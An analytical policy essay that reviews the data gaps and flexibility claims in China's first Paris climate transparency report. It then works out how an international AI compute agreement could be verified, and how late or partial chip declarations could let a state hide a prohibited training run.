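China received 19 written questions, all on 7 and 8 April 2026, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) collects the questions and answers. All seven except South Korea count as developed countries under the 1992 convention. The United States was no longer a Party.

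Both Japan and the European Union asked why the inventory stopped at 2021. Japan also asked which sectors or statistics caused the most trouble. China replied that it is a vast country with a huge number of emission sources, and that different statistics follow different production cycles. The data must be collected, processed, checked for quality, peer reviewed and approved by the responsible ministries before the inventory team can use them. China therefore could not yet guarantee figures only two years old. It gave the European Union the same answer, word for word, and did not name a sector or statistic in reply to Japan's question.

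South Korea asked China about the missing years since 1990. China said it had no consistent annual statistics covering every sector for the whole period, and that land use was especially difficult because the calculation needs data from even earlier. It said it would "explore the possibility" of developing data for those years. China added that it had met its obligation by using flexibility and reporting from 2020, which is correct under the rules.

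The second report will not include projections. When New Zealand asked whether it would, China said it had not made enough progress and was looking for financial and technical support. The European Union asked what help China needed and learned that the main obstacle was the lack of a long series of past data. China is therefore using one concession to justify another, since it has no projections because it has no long series, and it has no firm plan to complete the series. It now hopes to develop projections in the "mid-to-long term".

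The European Union also found a gap that China had not listed as flexibility. China left the capture and underground storage of carbon dioxide out of its inventory, citing limited data, although commercial storage has begun in the country. China answered that its projects were still moving from trials to commercial operation and did not yet produce reliable statistics. This may well be true, but China's table of flexibility claims therefore omits at least one gap caused by a lack of data.

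The questions and answers were polite. Governments may ask things that reviewers may not, and several of these questions came close to asking whether China really needed the relief. Each written question gets only one written answer, but China also presented its report at a UN meeting on 13 June 2026, in a session that allowed discussion. In *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress*, Chen (2026) showed emissions for 2021 next to energy figures for 2025.

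By then, the emissions figures were for a year that had ended almost four and a half years earlier. Flexibility accounts for only one year of that delay. Under the standard rule, China would have reported figures for 2022, which ended almost three and a half years before the session. The two-year grace period and the long wait between filing and questioning added more to the delay than flexibility did.

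### How far a lack of data explains the gaps

China could state by late May 2026 that non-fossil sources had supplied 21.7 percent of its energy in 2025. The contrast in Chen's presentation raises the question of why China could not give its 2022 emissions at the end of 2024.

China's answer to Japan gives part of an explanation. Energy statistics come out quickly, and capacity figures for wind and solar power are especially easy to produce. But an inventory also needs other data, such as figures on livestock, fertiliser, waste and land, so one late survey of farmland could delay the whole inventory.

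This explanation works less well for the energy sector. Xinhua's *China makes significant progress in climate action, charts green path* (2026) reports an official announcement of 21 October that carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP fell 17.7 percent between 2020 and 2025. China told Canada that it calculates this measure by dividing carbon dioxide from energy use and some industrial processes by GDP at constant prices. So the government had an estimate of those emissions for 2025 within ten months of the end of the year. The standard Paris rule would have given it two years to produce an estimate for 2022.

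China could fairly point out that an inventory needs final figures for each fuel and each use, while a headline figure can rest on preliminary energy totals, but this does not explain a gap of two years. The country's size does not settle the matter either, since China has more people to do the counting as well as far more sources to count. Azerbaijan, which complained of shortages of time and expertise, included 2022 in its first report. China could probably have reported 2022 for most of its emissions and lacked timely data only for the rest. The concession has no option for reporting only part of a year's emissions, so China did not need to identify which emissions it could have reported.

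China's case for leaving out years before 2020 is mixed. It has some of the data, having reported inventories for 1994, 2005, 2010, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2018. But it calculated many of these with older methods, so the results are not comparable. When China updated the 2005 inventory for the new report, net emissions rose 6 percent, from about 7.2 to 7.6 billion tonnes. Combining the old totals into one series would have been misleading.

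The same exercise also counts against China's explanation. If the team could rebuild its figures for 2005, it could presumably rebuild those for 2010 or 2014, when statistics were generally better. That would have taken work, and China may have had higher priorities for its staff, but flexibility under the rules is for countries that lack capacity. The explanation is much more convincing for 1990 and for land use.

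China used to publish some of the missing statistics, so a country's statistical capacity can evidently shrink through its own decisions. Since 2015 it has not released provincial figures for coal from underground and surface mines. The inventory team could no longer add up methane emissions region by region, so it multiplied later underground production by the average emission rate for 2014. A steel yearbook stopped including a breakdown by product after 2016, so the team had to take a similar shortcut for ferroalloys. It is unclear whether the authorities still collect these figures.

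The absence of projections is the hardest omission to explain by a lack of data. China's report estimates that the country will need 25.2 trillion yuan for climate action from 2024 to 2030, and about 243 trillion from 2031 to 2060. When Canada asked about the method, China said it had reviewed the literature, including work by Tsinghua University and a government research centre. Such estimates normally start from a scenario for future energy use and emissions. China could have taken emissions projections from the same literature and labelled them as unofficial, since the relief on projections explicitly allows less detail.

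China answered that it had no *official* model. An official projection would show roughly when the government expects emissions to peak and at what level, and Beijing may prefer not to be held to that. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence at least as well as the explanation that China lacked data.

Lack of money is a weak explanation for any of these gaps. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gave China $250,000 to prepare the report, and according to Chen, China's own public spending related to climate change was about 3 trillion yuan from 2020 to 2022. Lack of expertise is not a very convincing explanation either. In July 2026, China hosted a workshop where experts from 24 developing countries practised preparing these reports and applying the flexibility provisions (UN Climate Change, 2026). Chinese officials said the country had trained more than 10,000 experts from developing countries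 in total. Training others doesn't produce the missing land surveys, but it suggests that China lacks particular data and some internal coordination rather than general ability.

### What outside estimates can supply

Other governments do not have to rely on the report alone. For carbon dioxide from fuel, which makes up most of China's emissions, they can get fairly close to the missing years by themselves. The announcement of October 2026 is enough for a simple calculation:

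emissions in 2025 ÷ emissions in 2020 = (1 − 0.177) × (GDP in 2025 ÷ GDP in 2020)

If China's economy grew by 30 percent in those five years, emissions rose by about 7 percent (0.823 × 1.30 ≈ 1.07). Another estimate comes from the carbon market, which Xinhua reports covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65 percent of the national total. That would put the total below about 12.8 billion tonnes, compared with the 11.6 billion China reported for 2021.

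Climate Action Tracker (2025), an independent group that rates national climate policies, found that China's carbon dioxide emissions levelled off in 2024. It also projected China's total emissions for 2030, which China did not do, at 14.5 to 15.5 billion tonnes excluding land use. That is 1 to 8 percent above the figure China reported for 2021, if the two are comparable. The range is too wide to show whether emissions will be nearly flat or still growing noticeably.

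These estimates are not fully independent, because outside analysts usually start from China's own figures for coal, oil, gas, cement and GDP. They can catch an inconsistency or fill in a missing year, but an error in the underlying statistics would carry over into their results.

Measurements of the air avoid this problem. In an *atmospheric inversion*, scientists measure the concentration of a gas at several places and use a model of the winds to estimate how much entered the air and roughly where. Canada asked whether China uses such results. China said its inventory team had compared its figures with published inversions during internal checks and found the inversions too uncertain for regular use, because they varied more from year to year than the team's own calculations.

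That may be a sound technical judgment. Large swings can come from a poor model or too few measuring stations. They can also be real, and an inventory that applies the same emission rate every year would smooth them out. Outsiders can't easily tell which applies to China, because they need a run of years from both methods to compare trends, and the new inventory has only two consecutive years.

The loss therefore mainly affects the other gases. Methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases made up almost 19 percent of China's emissions in 2021, and most of them are hard to estimate from energy statistics. Going by the shares in Chen's presentation, emissions of fluorinated gases grew from about 125 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2005 to about 460 million in 2021. The new inventory does not show when in the fifteen years before 2020 most of this growth happened, or whether any policy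 slowed it.

An outside estimate also lacks the standing of an official one. Other governments can ask China to explain a figure it reported, but if they quote Climate Action Tracker, China can reply that the number is not its own. Even a good outside estimate therefore does not fully replace a missing entry, because a reporting system that relies on publicity needs figures that the country has accepted.

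### The second report

China must file its second biennial transparency report by 31 December 2026. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* did not list one from China on 20 May, and there had been no news of a filing by early December. The lack of a filing does not suggest a problem, since China filed its first report at the end of the month it was due.

The new report will show whether China acted on the vague promises in its first one. In 2025 China adopted a work plan for its climate reporting, which it says clarifies responsibilities and should make the inventory quicker to compile. It has said it will continue the annual series from 2020. Singapore, which also counts as a developing country, intends to go further and publish a full time series in its second report, according to PATPA's *Singapore’s BTR2* (2026).

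If China uses the same relief on timing again, its latest emissions figures will be for 2023. The standard rule would require figures through 2024, the year China's carbon dioxide emissions stopped rising, according to Climate Action Tracker.

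## What an AI verifier needs to be told and able to check

Outsiders could fill some of the gaps in China's emissions report with energy and economic statistics. A *verifier* in an AI agreement (the inspectorate or foreign government that checks declarations) could similarly estimate how many AI chips a country has bought and find the largest data centres in satellite images. It would have far more trouble learning what the chips were computing.

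### What a state would declare

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements ask for much the same information. In the order in which a verifier would use it, a state would declare:

1. the AI chips that it and its companies hold, and where they are
2. its data centres above a set size
3. its large training runs
4. what its remaining chips are doing

The list of chips and data centres shows how much computing the state could do and where inspectors should go. The list of training runs lets the verifier check whether each run stayed within the agreed limit. The verifier also needs to know where the remaining chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that governments can rule out a hidden project if they have located nearly all AI chips and confirmed that those chips are being used for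 something else.

The agreement would first have to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's total speed, its speed relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. This excludes most gaming cards and ordinary processors. Scher and Thiergart warn that the definition may need to change as developers learn to use other hardware.

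States would probably be more willing to declare what they own than how they use it. Baker and colleagues point out that a full declaration of use would include the models and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. The location of a data centre is less sensitive, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Comparing the chip count with production and sales

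A verifier can test a declared chip count because few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce leading AI chips.

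From the records of these companies and their customers, the verifier would work out how many chips the state ought to have:

expected chips = chips made or bought − chips sold abroad − chips scrapped

The verifier would then compare the result with the declaration. Suppose the records indicate 1,000,000 H100s and the state declares 960,000. Late paperwork or a few double-counted shipments might explain a gap of 4 percent. But the missing 40,000 chips could do more than a dozen training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, since each run needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed. The verifier would therefore have to pursue even a small percentage gap.

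Public data are not yet good enough to set a tight limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips and leave about a million unexplained, so a hidden cluster could still contain up to roughly a million chips. A verifier with access to the manufacturers' sales records should be able to set a lower limit.

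Chips that a country makes for itself are harder to count from abroad, because foreign companies' sales records don't include them. To count them, the verifier would need access to the country's factories. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections and cameras there, and records of each chip's path from the factory to its data centre. They consider this much easier for new chips than for the millions already in use, which no authority has tracked from the start.

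Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared chips are where the state says they are. They don't need to look at every chip. If they pick chips at random from the declared list and can identify each one reliably, their chance of finding at least one missing is

chance = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

With 5 percent of the chips missing, a sample of 100 chips would reveal the problem 99.4 percent of the time. With 1 percent missing, the same sample would reveal it 63 percent of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to reach 95 percent. Inspectors need a list to sample from, but they can test a list of a million chips with a few hundred checks. They may have to travel to many sites to make those checks.

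Inspection is the most mature of these methods. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that a chip registry and physical counts could both be ready within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable", but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and controlled exits could help keep track of chips between visits.

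Chips might eventually confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the location, though usually not to a particular building. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four years to prepare. They were unsure whether existing chips were secure enough for a verifier to trust the replies when the owner is a state.

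Export enforcement may provide an earlier trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways for the United States to check where its exported chips end up. One relatively established method is video inspection of data centres. A new one is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, which a buyer that no longer has them would struggle to do.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

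Proposals differ widely on how large a data centre should be before a state must declare it. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one starts monitoring or licensing at 16 H100s, another at the equivalent of roughly 100, and a third at the equivalent of roughly 1,000. Baker and colleagues focus on collections of thousands of chips and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical.

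A lower threshold would cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts (MW), the power that about 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these have no AI chips, but someone would have to check. A high threshold is easier to enforce but becomes less useful as developers get better at spreading one training run across several sites.

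For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and treat searching for buildings as a backup. They add that many data centres run sensitive government networks unrelated to AI, so a demand to inspect all of them would meet resistance.

The search would begin with satellite images. Analysts would look for the large cooling equipment that distinguishes data centres from other buildings, then exclude the sites the state has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 MW. They base this on a computer program that found every data centre above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

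Next, the verifier compares the remaining candidates with building permits, company documents and electricity records. Heavy, steady power use suggests but doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. If a site still looks suspicious, the verifier asks the state to explain it and requests a visit. The agreement would have to give inspectors the right to visit, since a state with something to hide would otherwise refuse.

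People may reveal activity that images don't show. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence from national agencies, which have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to violations it had not found itself. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a state that chooses its staff carefully, and the number of witnesses will fall as AI takes over more of the work.

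Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise predicts that a verifier will know about large clusters but perhaps not small secret ones. This matters for the whole system because a state that wanted to cheat would choose the method the verifier was least likely to detect.

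### Checking a declared training run

For a large training run, the state or its company would record the data, code, and settings, and save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. The verifier can test this record without repeating the whole run. It picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint from the start of each, trains the model on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten, it needs about 1 percent of the original compute. For a run that used 10,000 H100s for 100 days, 1,000 similar chips could do this check in ten days.

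The record also gives a second estimate of the size of the run. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers in the model, and *tokens* are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is close to the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP that 10,000 H100s would perform in 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, so the two accounts would support each other.

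They will not always agree so well, even when the state is honest, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that in theory needs 10^25 FLOP, but for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept as normal.

Re-running is less ready than inspection. Scher and Thiergart rated its feasibility as medium and expected it to take one to five years. Re-running requires a data centre that both sides trust, where the verifier can test the record without learning the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues add that a matching result does not by itself prove the record is genuine, so verifiers need further tests that researchers are still developing.

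### Accounting for the remaining chips

The verifier still has to confirm that the known chips did not do another large run that the state left out. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called *compute accounting*, in which the verifier adds up all the time that the chips were available and subtracts the time it can explain:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − chip-hours confirmed as permitted work

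The state passes if the unconfirmed computing is too small for a prohibited run. For example, a data centre with 20,000 H100s has 48 million chip-hours over 100 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 percent of full speed. If the verifier has confirmed 90 percent of the centre's work, 4.8 million chip-hours remain, which seems too few for that run.

But this result depends on the assumed speed. At full speed, the same run would take 2.8 million chip-hours, and the remainder would be more than enough for it. No real training run reaches full speed, so the right assumption is somewhere in between, and a cautious verifier would ask for more than 90 percent. The problem grows with the size of the data centre. With 200,000 chips, 6.9 million chip-hours would be only 1.4 percent of the total.

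The verifier can reduce its work by first excluding chips that could not take part in a large run, for example because they have no power. It can confirm other uses by re-running samples of the computation, as it does for training.

Another option is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Answering users' questions with a finished model requires far fewer chips to work together and much less traffic between groups. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready within a year, using existing equipment and without any access to code. It would hamper some legitimate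 uses, since limits tight enough to prevent training might allow a service that handles text but not one that handles images or video. Advances in training methods could make it less effective.

Inspectors can also check power use. They watch an approved program run, with temporary access to its code, and record its pattern of electricity use. Later they need only check that the pattern stays the same. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take less than two years. They did not expect power readings to be reliable without inspectors first seeing the code.

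Baker and colleagues organise these and other methods into six *layers*, each of which could in principle check everything by itself:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Verification has several layers so that a failure in one need not ruin the whole system. None of the three technical layers is ready for use against a determined state. Security features inside chips give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but their record is mixed, and a serious flaw could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Recording devices and sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise checks might require millions of these devices.

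*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of how its owner used it. The method covers only declared clusters, so finding undeclared ones would require other methods.

### Which checks depend on the state's own report

Several checks can start before the state has reported anything. Other governments can study satellite images, collect intelligence and review the sales records of companies outside the country. Whistleblowers can come forward without their government's permission, though Baker and colleagues think protected programmes would work much better if the government cooperated. Most other checks need a declaration, access to the site, or both. The table gives the ratings and preparation times that Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024.

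| Check | What it needs from the state | Feasibility and time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Nothing | High, under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | A list of chips and access to the site | High, under 1 year |
| Timed replies from chips | Chips with an internet connection and secure identities | High, 2 to 4 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Access to the site | High, under 1 year |
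| Power patterns | Access to the site and a temporary look at the code | High, under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of a training run | A full record of the run | Medium, 1 to 5 years |
| Compute accounting | A record of what all the chips did | Medium, under 1 year |

Checks that need nothing from the state can show that it probably has more chips or data centres than it admits. They cannot show the size of a particular training run or confirm that a data centre was doing permitted work. Without a declaration, there is nothing to re-run. Slow links still let inspectors rule out some kinds of training without knowing what the chips are doing instead, but the inspectors need access to the building.

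An outsider who knows how much coal a country burned can estimate the emissions from burning it fairly well, but a chip count gives only an upper limit on how much computing a country could have done. The same 10,000 chips might spend 100 days training one prohibited model, answering questions from the public, or sitting idle.

Emissions also drift beyond the country's borders, where scientists can measure them for an atmospheric inversion. A data centre gives off heat, which can help to locate it but does not identify the model or the data inside. A finished training run leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to measure.

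AI verifiers have an advantage because the most advanced AI chips pass through a handful of companies, while coal, oil and gas come from a great many mines and wells. An outsider might therefore get a better count of a country's chips than of some of its minor sources of emissions. But chips last for years, so one missing from a state's first declaration could still be in use, and still undeclared, when the state files its second.

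### Whose compute counts

A state must first know which chips to declare. National emissions inventories generally go by territory, so if a Chinese company burns coal in Indonesia, the emissions belong in Indonesia's report. An AI agreement could follow the same rule, but a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. China could accurately declare every chip on its territory and still omit a large training run by a Chinese company on chips in Malaysia.

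The United States faced this problem with its export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and confirmed this in 2014. So a Chinese company could remotely use an American chip located in another country, even though shipping that chip to China might have required a licence.

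A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

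Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that share their work as a single system count together. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, and existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

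The United States had already applied a similar test to chip sales. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and the other listed countries. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance came amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. The November rule extends this approach to chips that a company rents.

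Because this is an export control rather than a system of declarations, a verifier could not use it to learn how much compute Chinese companies use in total. But it offers a workable definition for an agreement, in which a state could declare the chips on its territory and the compute its companies own or rent elsewhere.

Each basis has gaps if a verifier uses it alone. The host country can count the machines and admit inspectors, but may know little about what foreign customers do with the machines. The customer's home country can demand records from the company but cannot send inspectors into a building abroad. Baker and colleagues would require declarations both from organisations that own large amounts of compute and from those that use it, which would let a verifier compare the two sets of declarations.

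For example, Malaysia might declare a data centre with 8,000 chips and report that a company with a Chinese parent rents 3,000 of them. China would declare the same 3,000 as compute that its companies use abroad. If China declared only 1,000, the verifier would know which contract to ask about. Only Malaysia's 8,000 would go into the world total, so no chip would be counted twice. Joint ventures and companies with owners in several countries would need a separate rule.

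*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes audits that could support this comparison. An inspector would check how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The method is new and relatively intrusive. Checking whether the declared use fits the customer's line of business is simpler and better established, but it would reveal little about an AI company, which would be expected to train models.

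Counting by control would also require the United States to declare the data centres that American cloud companies have in many other countries, along with the ones at home. The November rule already treats these overseas data centres as a separate group. It requires new licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers with an American parent company if the exporter reports the sale.

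Even a good rule on control would depend on the countries that host the data centres joining the agreement. If Malaysia stayed out, China could still declare what its companies rent there, but inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres and no Malaysian declaration to compare with China's. The same would apply to an American data centre in a country that had not joined.

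## What late, partial or less detailed reports would hide

An AI agreement could copy the Paris concessions almost word for word, with chips in place of emissions. In a climate report, most of the sixteen concessions deprive other governments of fairly little information. In a declaration of compute, some would still hide little, but others would let a state hide enough computing to break the agreement's main rule. Estimates of how many chips a state has and how fast that number is growing make it possible to calculate which concessions fall into each group.

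### How many chips China has

China is the obvious test case because it already uses the Paris relief. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from April 2026, adds up the AI chips that Chinese companies get through different channels, measured in *H100-equivalents* (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

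| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these are in China. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at about 10 percent and the US share at 72 percent.

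The examples below assume a round 2 million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (40 percent of an H100's full speed), and a training run of 90 days. The assumed speed is probably generous for Chinese chips, and outsiders don't know how close those chips come to their advertised performance.

### Old figures

With Paris relief, a country's newest emissions figures may be three years old when it files. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year and the newest figure is *L* years old, then

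true value = reported value × g^L

Emissions that grow 2 percent a year are about 6 percent higher after three years, so a three-year-old figure is still a good guide. A stock of chips that triples every year is 27 times as large after the same period. If data are three years old when reported and reports come every two years, the newest figure is five years old just before its replacement arrives, and the true number of chips is then 243 times the reported one.

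Threefold annual growth is close to recent estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Sales have grown a little more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

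China's stock may grow more slowly, since export controls limit what its companies can buy and make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that implies growth of about 1.4 times a year from the end of 2025 to 2028. The table shows how many times larger the true value would be than the reported one.

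| What grows | Growth per year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (assumed) | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| China's compute (IDC forecast) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Chips sold worldwide (since 2024) | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 98 |
| World stock of AI compute (2025) | 3 | 9 | 27 | 243 |
| Compute for frontier language models (since 2020) | 5 | 25 | 125 | 3,125 |

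The last row uses a growth rate from Epoch AI. The five-year column is an illustration rather than a forecast, because money and electricity will limit growth at some point. But some companies' computing stocks have already grown by very large factors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, so a two-year-old declaration would have shown 6 percent of what the company had.

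Other governments would know that an old figure was too low, but they would not know how much to adjust it. If a state's stock could have multiplied by anywhere from 1.4 to 3 each year, a three-year-old declaration of 2 million chips would be consistent with anywhere from 5.5 million to 54 million chips today.

Most of this loss would occur even without relief. The standard Paris rule already lets figures be two years old at filing, so they can be four years old by the time the next report arrives. If the number of chips tripled every year, the true number would be 9 times the reported one at filing and 81 times just before the next report. Relief would triple both multiples. Chip counts on the Paris timetable would therefore be of little use even if drafters refused every request for relief. A chip count would have to be no more than about 20 days old to be as accurate as three-year-old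 emissions data.

Reporting delays could keep a large data centre in Inner Mongolia out of a declaration. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site's construction using satellite images and company disclosures. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e, and by August 2026 the site had about 81,000. If China had to declare its data centres at the end of 2026, relief would let it describe 2023, when the site held no chips. The standard rule would let it describe 2024, before the first building opened. In both cases China could truthfully leave the site out, although by then its chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days at the assumed speed.

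For training runs, the problem is timing more than growth. By the time a three-year-old figure reached the verifier, a 90-day run would be over and the state would have had the finished model for years. If the state had to keep its records, inspectors could still re-run parts of the training, and the prospect of that might deter some violations.

### Small omissions

A country with Paris relief may leave out small sources that together make up less than 0.2 percent of its emissions. For a state with 2 million chips, 0.2 percent is 4,000 chips. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they could perform

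4,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the current threshold in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the wording). The EU then classes the model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page has the consolidated text of July 2026, the month in which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act.

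The threshold does not forbid larger runs, and it is starting to look low. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it reflected the technology of 2023, that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission has only been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

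The result does not depend much on the round figure of 2 million. For the 1.8 million H100e in China, the omission would be 3,600 H100e, enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, it would be 5,600 H100e, enough for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. The standard Paris limit of 0.1 percent would slow a hidden run but not prevent it, since 2,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days.

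The same omission is trivial in a climate report because emissions add up. If a country leaves out 0.2 percent of its emissions, other governments underestimate its contribution to warming by about 0.2 percent, whichever farm or factory is missing. But a limit on AI training applies to each run separately, so one hidden run can break it even if the rest of the declaration is accurate. The government would also choose which chips to omit, and if it wanted to hide a run, it would use those chips.

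Paris has a separate limit for each small category, but an equivalent limit for each data centre would not help much. With a 0.1 percent allowance, a state could still omit two sites of 2,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to combine sites of around 5,000 chips for a single large run, and better methods could make smaller sites useful too. A percentage limit would also let a state omit more chips as the stock grew. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year, an allowance of 4,000 chips would become 10,000 after one year and 62,500 after three.

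How much the omission matters depends on the size of run the agreement prohibits. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25 and two above 10^27.

| Limit on a run (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | About 320 | 0.016 percent |
| 10^25 | About 3,200 | 0.16 percent |
| 10^26 | About 32,000 | 1.6 percent |
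| 10^27 | About 320,000 | 16 percent |

Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, omitting 4,000 chips would be harmless for now, since they would need almost 20 years to reach it. They would need almost ten years to match the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The omission could therefore hide a model just above the EU threshold, but not one that took as much compute as Grok 4. This is only limited reassurance, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

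### Missing chip types, years and quality checks

An AI version of the Paris relief on gases might let a state report only its best-documented chip types. Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips, but ChinaTalk lists nine smaller Chinese makers whose chips total about 204,000 H100e. If China reported only Huawei's chips and foreign ones, it would omit about 11 percent of the compute on its territory.

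T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba, accounts for 70,500 H100e of that. On paper, its chips could perform 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 22 times the EU threshold. They may be much slower in practice, and their owners may not be able to combine them for one run, but the estimate is far enough above the threshold to allow for a large error. The Paris concession on gases doesn't limit how much can be left out, so a similar concession for chips would be far more dangerous than one modeled on the 0.2 percent rule.

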